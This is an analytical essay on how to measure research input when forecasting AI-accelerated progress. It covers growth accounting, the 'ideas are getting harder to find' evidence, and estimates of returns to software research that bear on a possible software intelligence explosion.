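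Human and AI researchers both use experiment compute. A cluster of chips that tests a new training method is equally useful whether a person or an AI system thought of the method. The 25-fold figure leaves out this compute. The 4% figure includes some of the spending on it, but not the fall in its price.

Better software, which accounts for the other factor of 10 in the 25-fold figure, is the hardest to classify. It resembles training because it increases what an AI system can do with a given chip. It also resembles new knowledge because once engineers have found a more efficient way to run a model, they can use it on every chip they own at almost no extra cost, whereas every person has to go through school separately.

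This difference matters in growth accounting. Jorgenson and Griliches adopted Abramovitz's view that an input is something scarce that has other uses, so gains that cost nothing belong in the residual. By that rule, inference compute counts as an input, while most of the benefit from copying better software goes in the residual.

The research that produced the software did cost money, however, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats research and development as a capital asset, like a machine. Research and development accounted for 0.7 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in business capital in 2024. An accountant could therefore count software as capital or leave it in the residual, but would treat human and AI researchers alike either way. The comparison of 25-fold with 4% treats them differently, because it counts better software as more AI labour but leaves out most of what people gain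 from new knowledge on the human side.

Forecasters still have a good reason to include software. In the feedback model, where R = C · A, better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers the next year, so leaving it out would remove the feedback the model is meant to study. The 25-fold figure can therefore be a sensible input to a forecast but a poor basis for claiming that AI effort grows hundreds of times faster than human effort.

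### What a symmetric comparison would need

A symmetric comparison has to count the same factors for human and AI researchers. The simplest version counts only the number of researchers, comparing growth in inference compute for AIs with growth in headcount for humans. A fuller version would also include skill, tools and knowledge on both sides.

The fuller version can use national statistics for people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods* divides growth in output per hour into contributions from capital per hour, labour composition and the residual, which correspond roughly to tools, skill and knowledge. In 2025 these contributed 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points to the 2.2% growth in output per hour. If researchers' productivity grew at the same rate, human research effort would grow by 6.3% a year instead of 4%. Researchers may well gain more from computers than the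 average worker, so the table also includes a case in which better tools make people and AI systems 10% more productive each year.

| What the comparison counts | AI growth | Human growth | Ratio of continuous rates | Growth of AI effort relative to human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies only | 2.5-fold | 4% | 23 | 2.4-fold |
| The original comparison | 25-fold | 4% | 82 | 24-fold |
| Human productivity rising 2.2% a year | 25-fold | 6.3% | 53 | 24-fold |
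| Shared tools adding 10% a year to both | 27.5-fold | 14.4% | 25 | 24-fold |

When shared tools improve by 10% a year, the ratio of growth rates falls by more than two thirds, even though the tools help AI and human researchers equally. But AI effort still grows 24-fold relative to human effort, as in the original comparison. Fodor's objection therefore seriously weakens the headline figure of 600, but it does much less to weaken the idea that AI effort could soon outgrow human effort. For human effort to keep pace through better tools alone, those tools would have to make people about 24 times more productive every year.

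The forecast of a century of progress in a decade also depends on β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The estimate of 2.4 comes from decades in which researchers' tools kept improving. Without better tools, the same number of researchers would have made less progress, and the estimate would have been higher. So the estimate already allows for better tools, even though R leaves them out.

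If R includes tools, β has to change too. With human input growing at 6.3% instead of 4%, and productivity still growing at about 1.25%, β is about 3.7. Ten years of 25-fold growth in AI effort would then produce about 440 years' worth of progress at the old pace, down from 670.

Which value of β to use depends on where better tools come from. If they come from research, faster research will produce them sooner, and it makes sense to leave them out of R and keep β at 2.4. If they come from years of building and buying equipment, they are a separate input, which more AI researchers would not automatically speed up. Chips depend partly on both, because research improves each new generation but someone still has to build the factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that equipment complements thinking, and their version of the equation with a separate physical input deals with much of the problem.

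### Weighting AI and human work by cost

Growth accounting also offers a way to combine people and AI systems into one total without deciding how many people each AI system is worth. It weights the growth of each by its share of what a laboratory spends on research labour:

growth of total input = (AI's cost share × growth of AI input) + (human cost share × growth of human input)

The growth rates are continuous. The answer depends heavily on AI's share of the cost when human input grows by 4% a year and AI input grows 25-fold. In the last column, the same percentage is instead AI's initial share of all researcher-equivalents, and the total is a simple sum.

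| AI's initial share | Total input after a year, by constant cost shares | Total input after a year, by simple addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% higher | 28% higher |
| 10% | 43% higher | 3.4-fold |
| 50% | 5.1-fold | 13-fold |

When AI is 1% of research spending, even 25-fold annual growth in AI effort adds only about three percentage points to the growth of the total. Growth accelerates later, as AI becomes a large part of spending. Weighting growth by cost share therefore supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's decision to begin their argument where AI and human effort are equal, but it also reduces the result at that point from 13-fold a year to about 5-fold.

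If the example laboratory spends equal amounts on AI systems and staff, and these shares stay constant, its total input rises by the square root of 25, or 5-fold, because the staff does not grow. With λ at 0.75, the pace of progress rises 3.3-fold. Simple addition gave a 13-fold rise in total input and a 6.8-fold rise in the pace of progress.

The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about how well AI work replaces human work. Adding AI and human work together treats them as perfect substitutes, so the 25,000th AI researcher-equivalent adds as much as the first, and as much as a person. The other method holds cost shares constant, which implies an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. A 1% increase in AI work then always raises the total by 0.5%, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. By the end of the year, one more unit of AI work adds only a twenty-fifth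 as much as one more person.

Cost shares can change, and how they change is evidence about σ. If AI work could replace human work perfectly, each researcher-equivalent would stay worth a full human salary, and AI's share of the total value would rise from 50% to 96%. A calculation that updated the shares continuously would then also give 13-fold, the same as simple addition. If σ were 0.5, AI's share would fall to 4% as its work became abundant and cheap.

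Statistical agencies update their weights. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes* explain that its index weights each input by its average cost share over the current and previous years. Suppose the laboratory's spending on inference compute rises 2.5-fold, in line with its chips, while its wage bill stays the same. AI's cost share then rises from 50% to 71%, averaging 61%, and total input rises about 7-fold.

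| Case | AI's share after a year | Rise in R | Rise in pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 4% | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Constant shares (σ = 1) | 50% | 5-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Inference spending up 2.5-fold | 71% | 7-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Perfect substitutes | 96% | 13-fold | 6.8-fold |

The third case is equivalent to a σ of about 1.4 if the laboratory spends to get the most research for its money. That is a strong assumption, because a laboratory may also buy chips because investors expect it to or because it wants them for customers later. Still, how AI companies divide their research budgets between staff and inference is better evidence about σ than most of what forecasters use.

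### Why prices may mislead

All of this relies on prices to measure what one more unit of AI or human work contributes. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* tests a consequence of Solow's assumptions, that changes in demand should not affect the residual, and finds that it fails in many industries. The leading explanation is that firms have market power and economies of scale. Both are common in AI, where a few companies sell the best models and training a model costs far more than running another copy.

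A laboratory that runs its own models can also value their work at at least two prices: what customers pay, or what the chips and electricity cost. Suppose the example laboratory's AI systems account for half of its research labour costs at list prices, but cost a third as much to run. Valuing their work at running cost lowers their share from 50% to 25%. Although the research is the same, a 25-fold increase in the AI systems' work then raises total input 2.2-fold instead of 5-fold.

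Shortages cause the opposite error. When a laboratory cannot get as many chips as it wants, an extra hour of AI work is worth more than it costs, so the cost share understates AI's contribution. Wages are also an imperfect measure of what researchers contribute. A researcher's salary includes little of the value that other companies get from a published discovery, and pay gaps between groups may reflect discrimination as well as productivity.

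New abilities are the hardest to account for. If next year's AI systems can choose experiments that this year's cannot, that kind of work has no earlier price, and its growth from zero cannot be expressed as a percentage. Jorgenson and Griliches noted the same problem for new inputs generally and suggested estimating each input's contribution directly from the production function. An AI laboratory could do this by giving some teams more inference compute than others, keeping staff and experiment compute equal, and comparing the teams' progress.

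## Counting researchers by money: the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

MacAskill and Moorhouse took the β of 2.4 in their forecast from Bloom and colleagues, whose study is the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The study's main measure of research input starts from spending rather than a headcount. This works reasonably well for a national economy, but much less well for a company that spends most of its research budget on chips.

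### From spending to researchers

The measure is a simple division:

effective number of researchers = research spending ÷ yearly pay of a skilled worker

Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the pay of a skilled worker, which they measured as the average income of American men with at least four years of college. If an organisation spends $10 million a year on research and a skilled worker earns $100,000, it has 100 effective researchers. If it employs only 60 people and spends the other $4 million on equipment and materials, that $4 million counts as the 40 people it could have paid for.

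"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research input as R&D spending divided by the wage of high-skilled workers. It uses this measure instead of a headcount because a headcount leaves out equipment and counts every researcher equally. If a laboratory expands by hiring less able people at lower pay, its spending rises by a smaller percentage than its headcount.

The reason for dividing by pay, and not by a general price index, is less obvious. Suppose that new ideas are proportional to research spending E, measured in goods, so that dA/dt = α · E. Dividing by A, then multiplying and dividing by the wage w, gives:

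growth rate of A = (α · w/A) · (E/w)

In the long run, wages (w) rise roughly in line with technology (A), so w/A stays about constant. If ideas were not getting harder to find, constant research spending relative to wages (E/w) would therefore produce constant growth. An analyst who deflated research spending by a price index instead of wages would see it rise as the economy got richer while growth stayed the same, and would wrongly conclude that ideas were getting harder to find. This argument depends on wages keeping pace with A.

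Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by the effective number of researchers. In the Jones equation with λ = 1, this ratio equals δ · A^(−β), so:

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of A

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" sets λ to 1 partly because measuring research by spending already gives less weight to weaker recruits. It also gives two other reasons: duplication should matter less when research expands gradually, and economists have not agreed on any other value.

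### The economy, chips, crops, medicine and firms

For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues compared total factor productivity growth in each decade with investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. In the 2017 version of the study, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Slower total factor productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two of this fall, and the rise in effort accounts for the rest.

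National totals could mislead, because in an economy that keeps inventing new products, the total number of researchers may grow while the number working on each product does not. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual technologies and firms.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
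| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.1 |

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has the lowest β of these cases even though research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Chip density grew by 35% a year while productivity fell, so β is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. Productivity fell quickly because demand for better chips made it worth adding researchers quickly, so the industry used up the easier improvements sooner.

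The 18-fold rise in effort covers 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, but counts only the chip-related share of research at conglomerates such as IBM. A narrower count, which includes only the chip-related share of every firm's research, gives an 8-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Erdil and colleagues warned that narrow counts have this problem in young fields.

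The crop estimates are just as sensitive to what counts as relevant research. Average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For cotton, β is 2.5 if only research on seeds counts, but −0.9 if research on pesticides and other crop protection counts too, which would mean that progress was getting easier.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues adjusted pharmaceutical companies' research spending for pay and compared it with the number of new drugs approved each year. That number had barely changed. They had no spending figures for individual diseases, so they counted publications. Years of life saved per publication on a cancer trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The medical cases have no β because years of life saved and drug approvals do not grow by a steady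 percentage.

The firm data cover a much wider range of industries but measure ideas less directly, through growth in sales, employment or stock market value. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms. Some of this decline may reflect firms maturing, since a company that has already won most of its market will grow more slowly however good its research is.

The evidence for diminishing returns is broad, but it does not yield a single value of β that a forecaster could apply to a new field. Chips are the closest of these cases to AI software, and their β is about a seventeenth of the value for the economy as a whole.

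### Percentages or absolute amounts

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the 2017 version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if an idea is defined as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, but asks why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that this definition is a convenience, and write that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

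The choice of benchmark makes little difference for the whole economy. The economy's productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 1% gain was about three times as large in absolute terms by the end. Research productivity fell about 14-fold when measured in absolute gains, compared with 41-fold when measured in percentage gains.

For chips, the finding that ideas are getting harder to find reverses if we measure research productivity by the number of transistors each researcher adds instead of by percentage growth. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher was therefore adding about 165,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971.

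The Jones equation explains the difference. Absolute progress per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), so it rises as technology advances if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. Both descriptions give the same forecast because they use the same equation and the same β. The objection is therefore a good one against the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", but it doesn't change the estimates of β.

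### Less able recruits

Researchers' share of the American workforce grew from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that this expansion drew in less able people, and estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49%.

Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. In surveys between 2010 and 2015, researchers who left for other work earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than the average researcher. Pay among graduates also became more unequal as more people went to college. In their model, this means that the newest graduates were increasingly less able than the strongest ones, and almost all of the 49% comes from this expansion of college.

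Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that their estimate attributes the entire rise in graduates' pay inequality to differences in ability. If technology or weaker trade unions also widened pay gaps, ability fell by less than they estimate, but it fell by more if other forces were narrowing those gaps. Their model does fit some outside evidence, since it implies that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 32% larger if their average ability had not fallen, close to an earlier study's estimate of about 30%.

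Bloom and colleagues expected spending to adjust automatically for weaker recruits, but dividing it by average pay can undo the adjustment. For example, a laboratory with 100 people earning $100,000 each might hire 100 more who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. Spending rises from $10 million to $15 million, which correctly represents the work of 150 of the original researchers. But average pay falls to $75,000, and dividing $15 million by $75,000 gives 200, the headcount. The right divisor is the price of a fixed amount of ability, which nobody observes directly.

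Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the pay of all male graduates, not just researchers, but this does not avoid the problem if the average ability of graduates has fallen, a possibility they acknowledge. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), they recalculate β assuming that pay for a graduate of constant ability grew one percentage point faster each year than average graduate pay. This is close to Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of a 49% fall over 57 years, or about 1.2% a year. Another version divides spending by national income per person.

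| Measure of research input for the whole economy | β |
|---|---|
| Spending divided by graduate pay | 3.4 |
| Spending divided by national income per person | 2.6 |
| Spending divided by graduate pay, with pay growing 1 point faster | 2.5 |
| Headcount, from 1960 | 1.7 |
| Headcount adjusted for falling ability, from 1960 | 0.9 |

The last two rows come from Ekerdt and Wu. Productivity grows at 1.5% a year and the number of researchers at 2.6%, so β is 2.6 divided by 1.5, or about 1.7. Subtracting the decline in researchers' ability lowers the growth of research input to about 1.4% a year and β to about 0.9. Their values start lower than those of Bloom and colleagues partly because their data begin in 1960, after three decades of rapid growth in measured research effort. For chip density, by contrast, β stays at 0.2 with either alternative divisor.

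Ekerdt and Wu call the decline in ability transitional because it ends once researchers stop growing as a share of the workforce. They calculate that separating this decline from the permanent difficulty of finding ideas raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85. In their example, with the population growing at 1% a year, income per person would grow by 1.08% a year instead of 0.58%.

This correction is especially relevant to AI because copies of an AI system are equally able, so running more of them does not lower average ability. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, a forecaster who multiplies identical AI researchers should use a β that excludes the decline in human ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse's β of 2.4 does not exclude it, although it is close to the adjusted figures in the table. Their value is lower than 3.4 mainly because they set λ to 0.75 instead of 1.

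### Whether ideas still turn into growth

Because Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, anything else that slows growth makes ideas look scarcer. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) instead measures ideas by patents. It links American patents to census records of all private employers between 1977 and 2021, then studies separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

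Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, which Bloom and colleagues used for their firm-level evidence, but these companies hold a shrinking share of patents. Fort and colleagues also estimated that when a firm increased its research spending by 1%, it obtained about 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more by 2016.

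Fort and colleagues found similar increases when they counted citations by other firms, or only "breakthrough" patents. The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its sales per worker also stayed about as strong as before. Both findings are evidence against the possibility that patents became easier to obtain or less valuable. Growth in sales per worker did weaken, especially after 2002, but only in the part that firms' own patents did not predict.

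The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues measure new ideas per unit of research, which in the Jones equation is proportional to A^(1−β) and rises if β is below 1. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per unit of research, which is proportional to A^(−β) and falls if β is above 0. A β between 0 and 1 would therefore fit both if each patent adds about the same amount to technology. Ekerdt and Wu's value of 0.9 lies in this range, but 3.4 does not.

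If something other than a shortage of ideas has been holding back growth, the aggregate β is too high. Suppose that new ideas alone would have raised productivity by 2.5% a year, but tighter regulation or weaker competition reduced that by one percentage point. With research input growing at 4.3% a year, actual growth of 1.5% implies a β of 2.9, while the value that describes the search for ideas is 1.7. A sudden expansion of research would then produce more growth than the higher β predicts, unless it also tightened regulation or weakened competition further.

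Fort and colleagues do not identify what has held growth back, and they accept that patents represent only some ideas. They raise the possibility that firms now benefit less from each other's discoveries. If so, the return on research has fallen after all, but the decline would not be visible in each firm's own patents.

Spending may also have become a worse measure of useful research. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) argue that established firms hire researchers partly to protect themselves from competitors, which could explain why research spending has risen while productivity growth has slowed. If so, research that matters for progress has grown more slowly than spending, which again lowers β.

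They also find that the supply of research labour responds little to pay. When firms compete for a nearly fixed number of researchers, much of the extra money goes into higher salaries. Dividing total research spending by the pay of an average graduate then counts those raises as additional researchers. AI companies compete for a small group of experienced researchers, so their spending would need to be divided by what those researchers earn.

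### A laboratory that spends mostly on computing power

Suppose the example laboratory's budget has doubled every year for four years and is now $5 billion. Computing power has taken four fifths of the budget throughout, and now takes $4 billion. The other $1 billion pays 1,000 researchers an average of $1 million each. Researchers' pay has risen by 10% a year, while the price of a given amount of computing power has fallen by 30% a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues used. Software efficiency, A, has grown 2.5-fold a year.

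The budget grew 16-fold over the four years. Pay rose to 1.46 times its starting level, so dividing the budget's growth by the growth in pay gives an 11-fold rise in research input. Dividing instead by the change in the price of computing power, which fell to 0.24 times its starting level, gives a 67-fold rise.

| Budget divided by | Yearly growth in input | Growth over four years | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
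| Researchers' pay | 1.8-fold | 11-fold | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Both prices, weighted by share of budget | 2.6-fold | 46-fold | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Price of computing power | 2.9-fold | 67-fold | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Software efficiency grew at the same rate every year, so measured research productivity fell by as much as measured input rose, which was 11-fold or 67-fold depending on the divisor. The values of β are calculated from continuous growth rates, with λ set to 1. With pay as the divisor, r is 1.5, and the simplest model predicts a software intelligence explosion once AI systems do all the research. But if the divisor is the price of computing power, r is 0.87, and the same model predicts that progress will slow.

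Dividing the budget by pay converts the $4 billion of computing power into 4,000 imaginary researchers. Since staff costs have stayed at a fifth of the budget, the result grows exactly as fast as the headcount, which rose from about 90 people to 1,000. It does not reflect the enormous growth in what the laboratory can compute. Dividing by the price of computing power is the opposite mistake, because it treats salaries as if they bought ever more researchers per dollar.

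Bloom and colleagues can divide research spending by pay and largely ignore equipment because wages and technology rise together in the American economy. In an AI lab, the relevant technology is software efficiency, which grows 2.5-fold a year while pay rises by 10%. One researcher's salary also buys 57% more computing power each year. The derivation that justified dividing by pay therefore does not apply to AI labs.

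The version with both prices is better than either extreme. But weighting by budget shares again implies a σ of about 1. If experiments and researchers are stronger complements than that, the slower-growing input should get more weight.

### Why β and the measure of input must match

Each β in the table reproduces the laboratory's past growth in software efficiency when combined with the input measure used to derive it. For pay-adjusted input, dividing the continuous growth rate of 0.60 by a β of 0.65 gives a 2.5-fold yearly rise in software efficiency. For computing-adjusted input, dividing 1.05 by 1.15 gives the same rise.

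Pairing one input series with the β estimated from the other gives wrong answers even for past years. Computing-adjusted input with the β from the pay-adjusted series implies that efficiency rises fivefold a year, while pay-adjusted input with the β from the computing-adjusted series implies only a 1.7-fold rise.

If two measures of research input grew at rates g₁ and g₂ while technology followed the same path, then β₁/β₂ = g₁/g₂. A forecaster can use this to convert β from one measure to the other, but only while g₁/g₂ stays constant. Rapid automation would probably change that ratio, as it does in the year when the example laboratory's AI systems increase their work 25-fold.

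Suppose that at the start of that year the laboratory is spending $1 billion of its computing budget on running AI systems and $3 billion on experiments. As before, only inference compute grows, by a factor of 2.5. If pay rises by 10% and the price of renting computing power falls by 30%, the laboratory spends $1.1 billion on staff, $1.75 billion on AI systems and $2.1 billion on experiments. The total is $4.95 billion, slightly less than the year before.

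| Measure of R | Change over the year | Change in pace of progress (λ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget divided by pay | 10% lower | 8% lower |
| Budget divided by price of computing power | 41% higher | 30% higher |
| People plus AI researcher-equivalents | 13-fold | 6.8-fold |

Both monetary measures value the AI systems' work at what it costs, so they leave out the tenfold improvement in the software that runs them. They would barely register an intelligence explosion. Adding up researcher-equivalents does register it, but this measure needs its own β, estimated from a period in which AI systems already did a substantial share of research, and there has been very little such history.

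MacAskill and Moorhouse combine a β based on pay-adjusted spending with a forecast of AI researcher-equivalents. The mismatch between these measures is modest for past decades, because people did nearly all the thinking and research spending grew about as fast as the number of researchers. But laboratories were also buying more equipment in those decades, so a forecast in which only cognitive work grows applies the historical β to a kind of growth that is absent from the historical data.

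Their version with a separate physical input is a closer match, though its β should also change. If research equipment historically grew by 6% a year and the number of researchers by 4%, then combined input, with weights of 0.3 on equipment and 0.7 on researchers, grew by 4.6% a year, and β rises from 2.4 to about 2.8. If equipment is then held fixed for a decade while AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, the higher β lowers the forecast from 440 years' worth of progress to about 390.

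## Counting only people at AI labs: estimates of the returns to software research

Spending is a poor measure of research input at an AI company, so most estimates of r for AI software divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of some count of researchers.

Economists often quote continuous growth rates in log points: 0.69 log points a year means doubling every year.

Nobody outside the AI companies has a long record of who worked on their models, so researchers have used substitutes. For example, they have counted published papers, their authors, or the staff of a single company. The best data come from computer chess, where research input is measured by something other than the number of people.

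### Computer chess

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, measure how much each new version improves its play. Erdil and colleagues used these records for 2013 to 2024 to estimate how much less computing time the program needed to play equally well. They treated a gain of about 99 rating points as equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

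Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the full Jones equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of about 0.53 to 1.12.

The two results differ because dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research input gives r only once both have settled into steady growth. With r at 0.83, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. If that estimate is right, most of Stockfish's progress was a temporary level effect. Other young fields could easily have the same problem, but there is too little data on them to check.

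The chess result also has weaknesses. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so testing may partly follow progress instead of causing it, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. Chess programs are also very different from language models. Still, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gives chess more weight than any other field because chess has the best data.

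### Four fields with one measurement each

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research input by the number of different authors who had published on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Yearly growth in authors | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 90% | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
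| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 60% | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Dividing each field's rate of progress by the simple ratio that Erdil and colleagues report for it gives the growth in authors. SAT solvers have the highest r, even though they improved much more slowly than computer vision, because very few people joined the field. The estimate of their rate of progress is also the roughest, since it combines a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

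One measurement cannot determine the parameters of the Jones equation, so Erdil and colleagues started with a range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used the measurement to narrow it. The resulting medians are mostly close to the estimates from simple division, a method whose estimate for chess was almost three times too high. With so little data, they also could not test whether the equation fits these fields.

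Some of the estimates for these fields also don't measure how much AI labour each chip yields, which is the quantity required for the feedback model. The computer vision estimate measures the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs to learn a task.

### From computer vision to AI researchers

Eth and Davidson's 2025 analysis for Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If research has been growing steadily for a while, this gives the same answer as dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research.

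They took the estimates from Erdil and colleagues and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. They allowed for r to be up to twice as high because of improvements made after training, such as better prompting and faster thinking, and perhaps to double again because of new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4.

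All of this evidence comes from years when computing power was growing fast, so Eth and Davidson lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a future in which hardware stays fixed. The data alone would have favoured an explosion, but their judgement about hardware left the question open.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made similar adjustments one at a time:

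| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces abler models | 2.8 |
| Models improve after training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, or from one third of the median of 1.2 to three times it. Tadepalli lists the 1.2 as an estimate for computer vision, but only the 1.4 estimate comes from that field.

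The adjustment for more capable models raises the estimate the most. Small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden used 2. Without this adjustment, the final figure would be 0.6. The adjustment for larger machines has a firmer basis. Epoch AI had found that efficiency in computer vision doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI had found a doubling time of 16 months when it measured the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied r by 9/16.

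A reader could reasonably accept every step and still put little trust in the result, because the measured part of the estimate is 1.4 and the adjustments first nearly triple it, then cut it by 70%.

### From r to speed and size

Davidson and Houlden's forecast begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant from then on. Their model advances one doubling of software at a time:

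next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

The exponent p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Its median value is 0.3, the product of a λ of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5 on thinking as opposed to experiments. The estimate of r includes the same weight, so it measures the returns to thinking alone on fixed hardware.

The starting speed depends on how much the new AI workforce helps. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because in this model faster thinking causes no duplication. Together, these changes provide 900 times as much cognitive labour and make the pace 15 times faster. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, partly because weaker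 AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement worth as much as twice the number of AI researchers. An eightfold speed-up shortens this to about 11 days. Leaving aside any limit on how good software can get, here is how ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would then unfold:

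| r | Time for ten doublings | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 8 days |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 19 days |

At the recent pace, ten doublings would take two and a half years. Progress in the first few months is therefore very fast on either side of r = 1, so the threshold matters less in that period than the debate over it suggests. The initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden put between 2 and 32, matters more. Eth and Davidson give a similar example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Progress slows from the start, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

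The size of the explosion depends on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training the first AI system of this kind would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up and learning a profession. Human learning is also inefficient, since people spend little of their time studying material relevant to their work. Allowing for both, they put the limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, though they say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the model, r falls with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

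Running the model many times with different values produced these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The years refer to all AI progress, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to growing computing power. Making three years of AI progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. The probabilities hardly change if new models have to be trained from scratch, and Davidson and Houlden reach the same broad conclusion if AI takes over research gradually.

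For the example laboratory, counting only people gives an R of 1,000 at both the start and the end of the year, which leaves out the 25-fold rise in AI work. Davidson and Houlden use people to estimate r, then count AI systems as well in the forecast. With p at 0.3, the laboratory's 13-fold rise in people and researcher-equivalents combined makes progress 2.2 times as fast, compared with 6.8 times under simple addition and a λ of 0.75.

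### The computing power left out of the count

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended these estimates to language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. They hoped that paper counts would reflect differences in researchers' productivity better than a headcount. Tadepalli gives their central estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). The language model figure favours an explosion more than any other estimate for a major field of AI.

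Ho and Whitfill do not put much trust in this estimate. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which today's language models use and which owe much to computer vision. Counting staff at AI companies leaves out academics. Both omissions probably make r too low, because research outside the companies has grown more slowly than research inside them. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress, which they had to assume was constant.

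The most serious omission, the chips used for experiments, has the opposite effect and can make the estimate of r too high. AI companies bought these chips even faster than they hired people. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year, or 2.3-fold, while its spending on computing power grew by about 1.3 log points a year, or 3.7-fold. If some of the progress came from the extra experiments, counting only people wrongly attributes it to the growth in staff.

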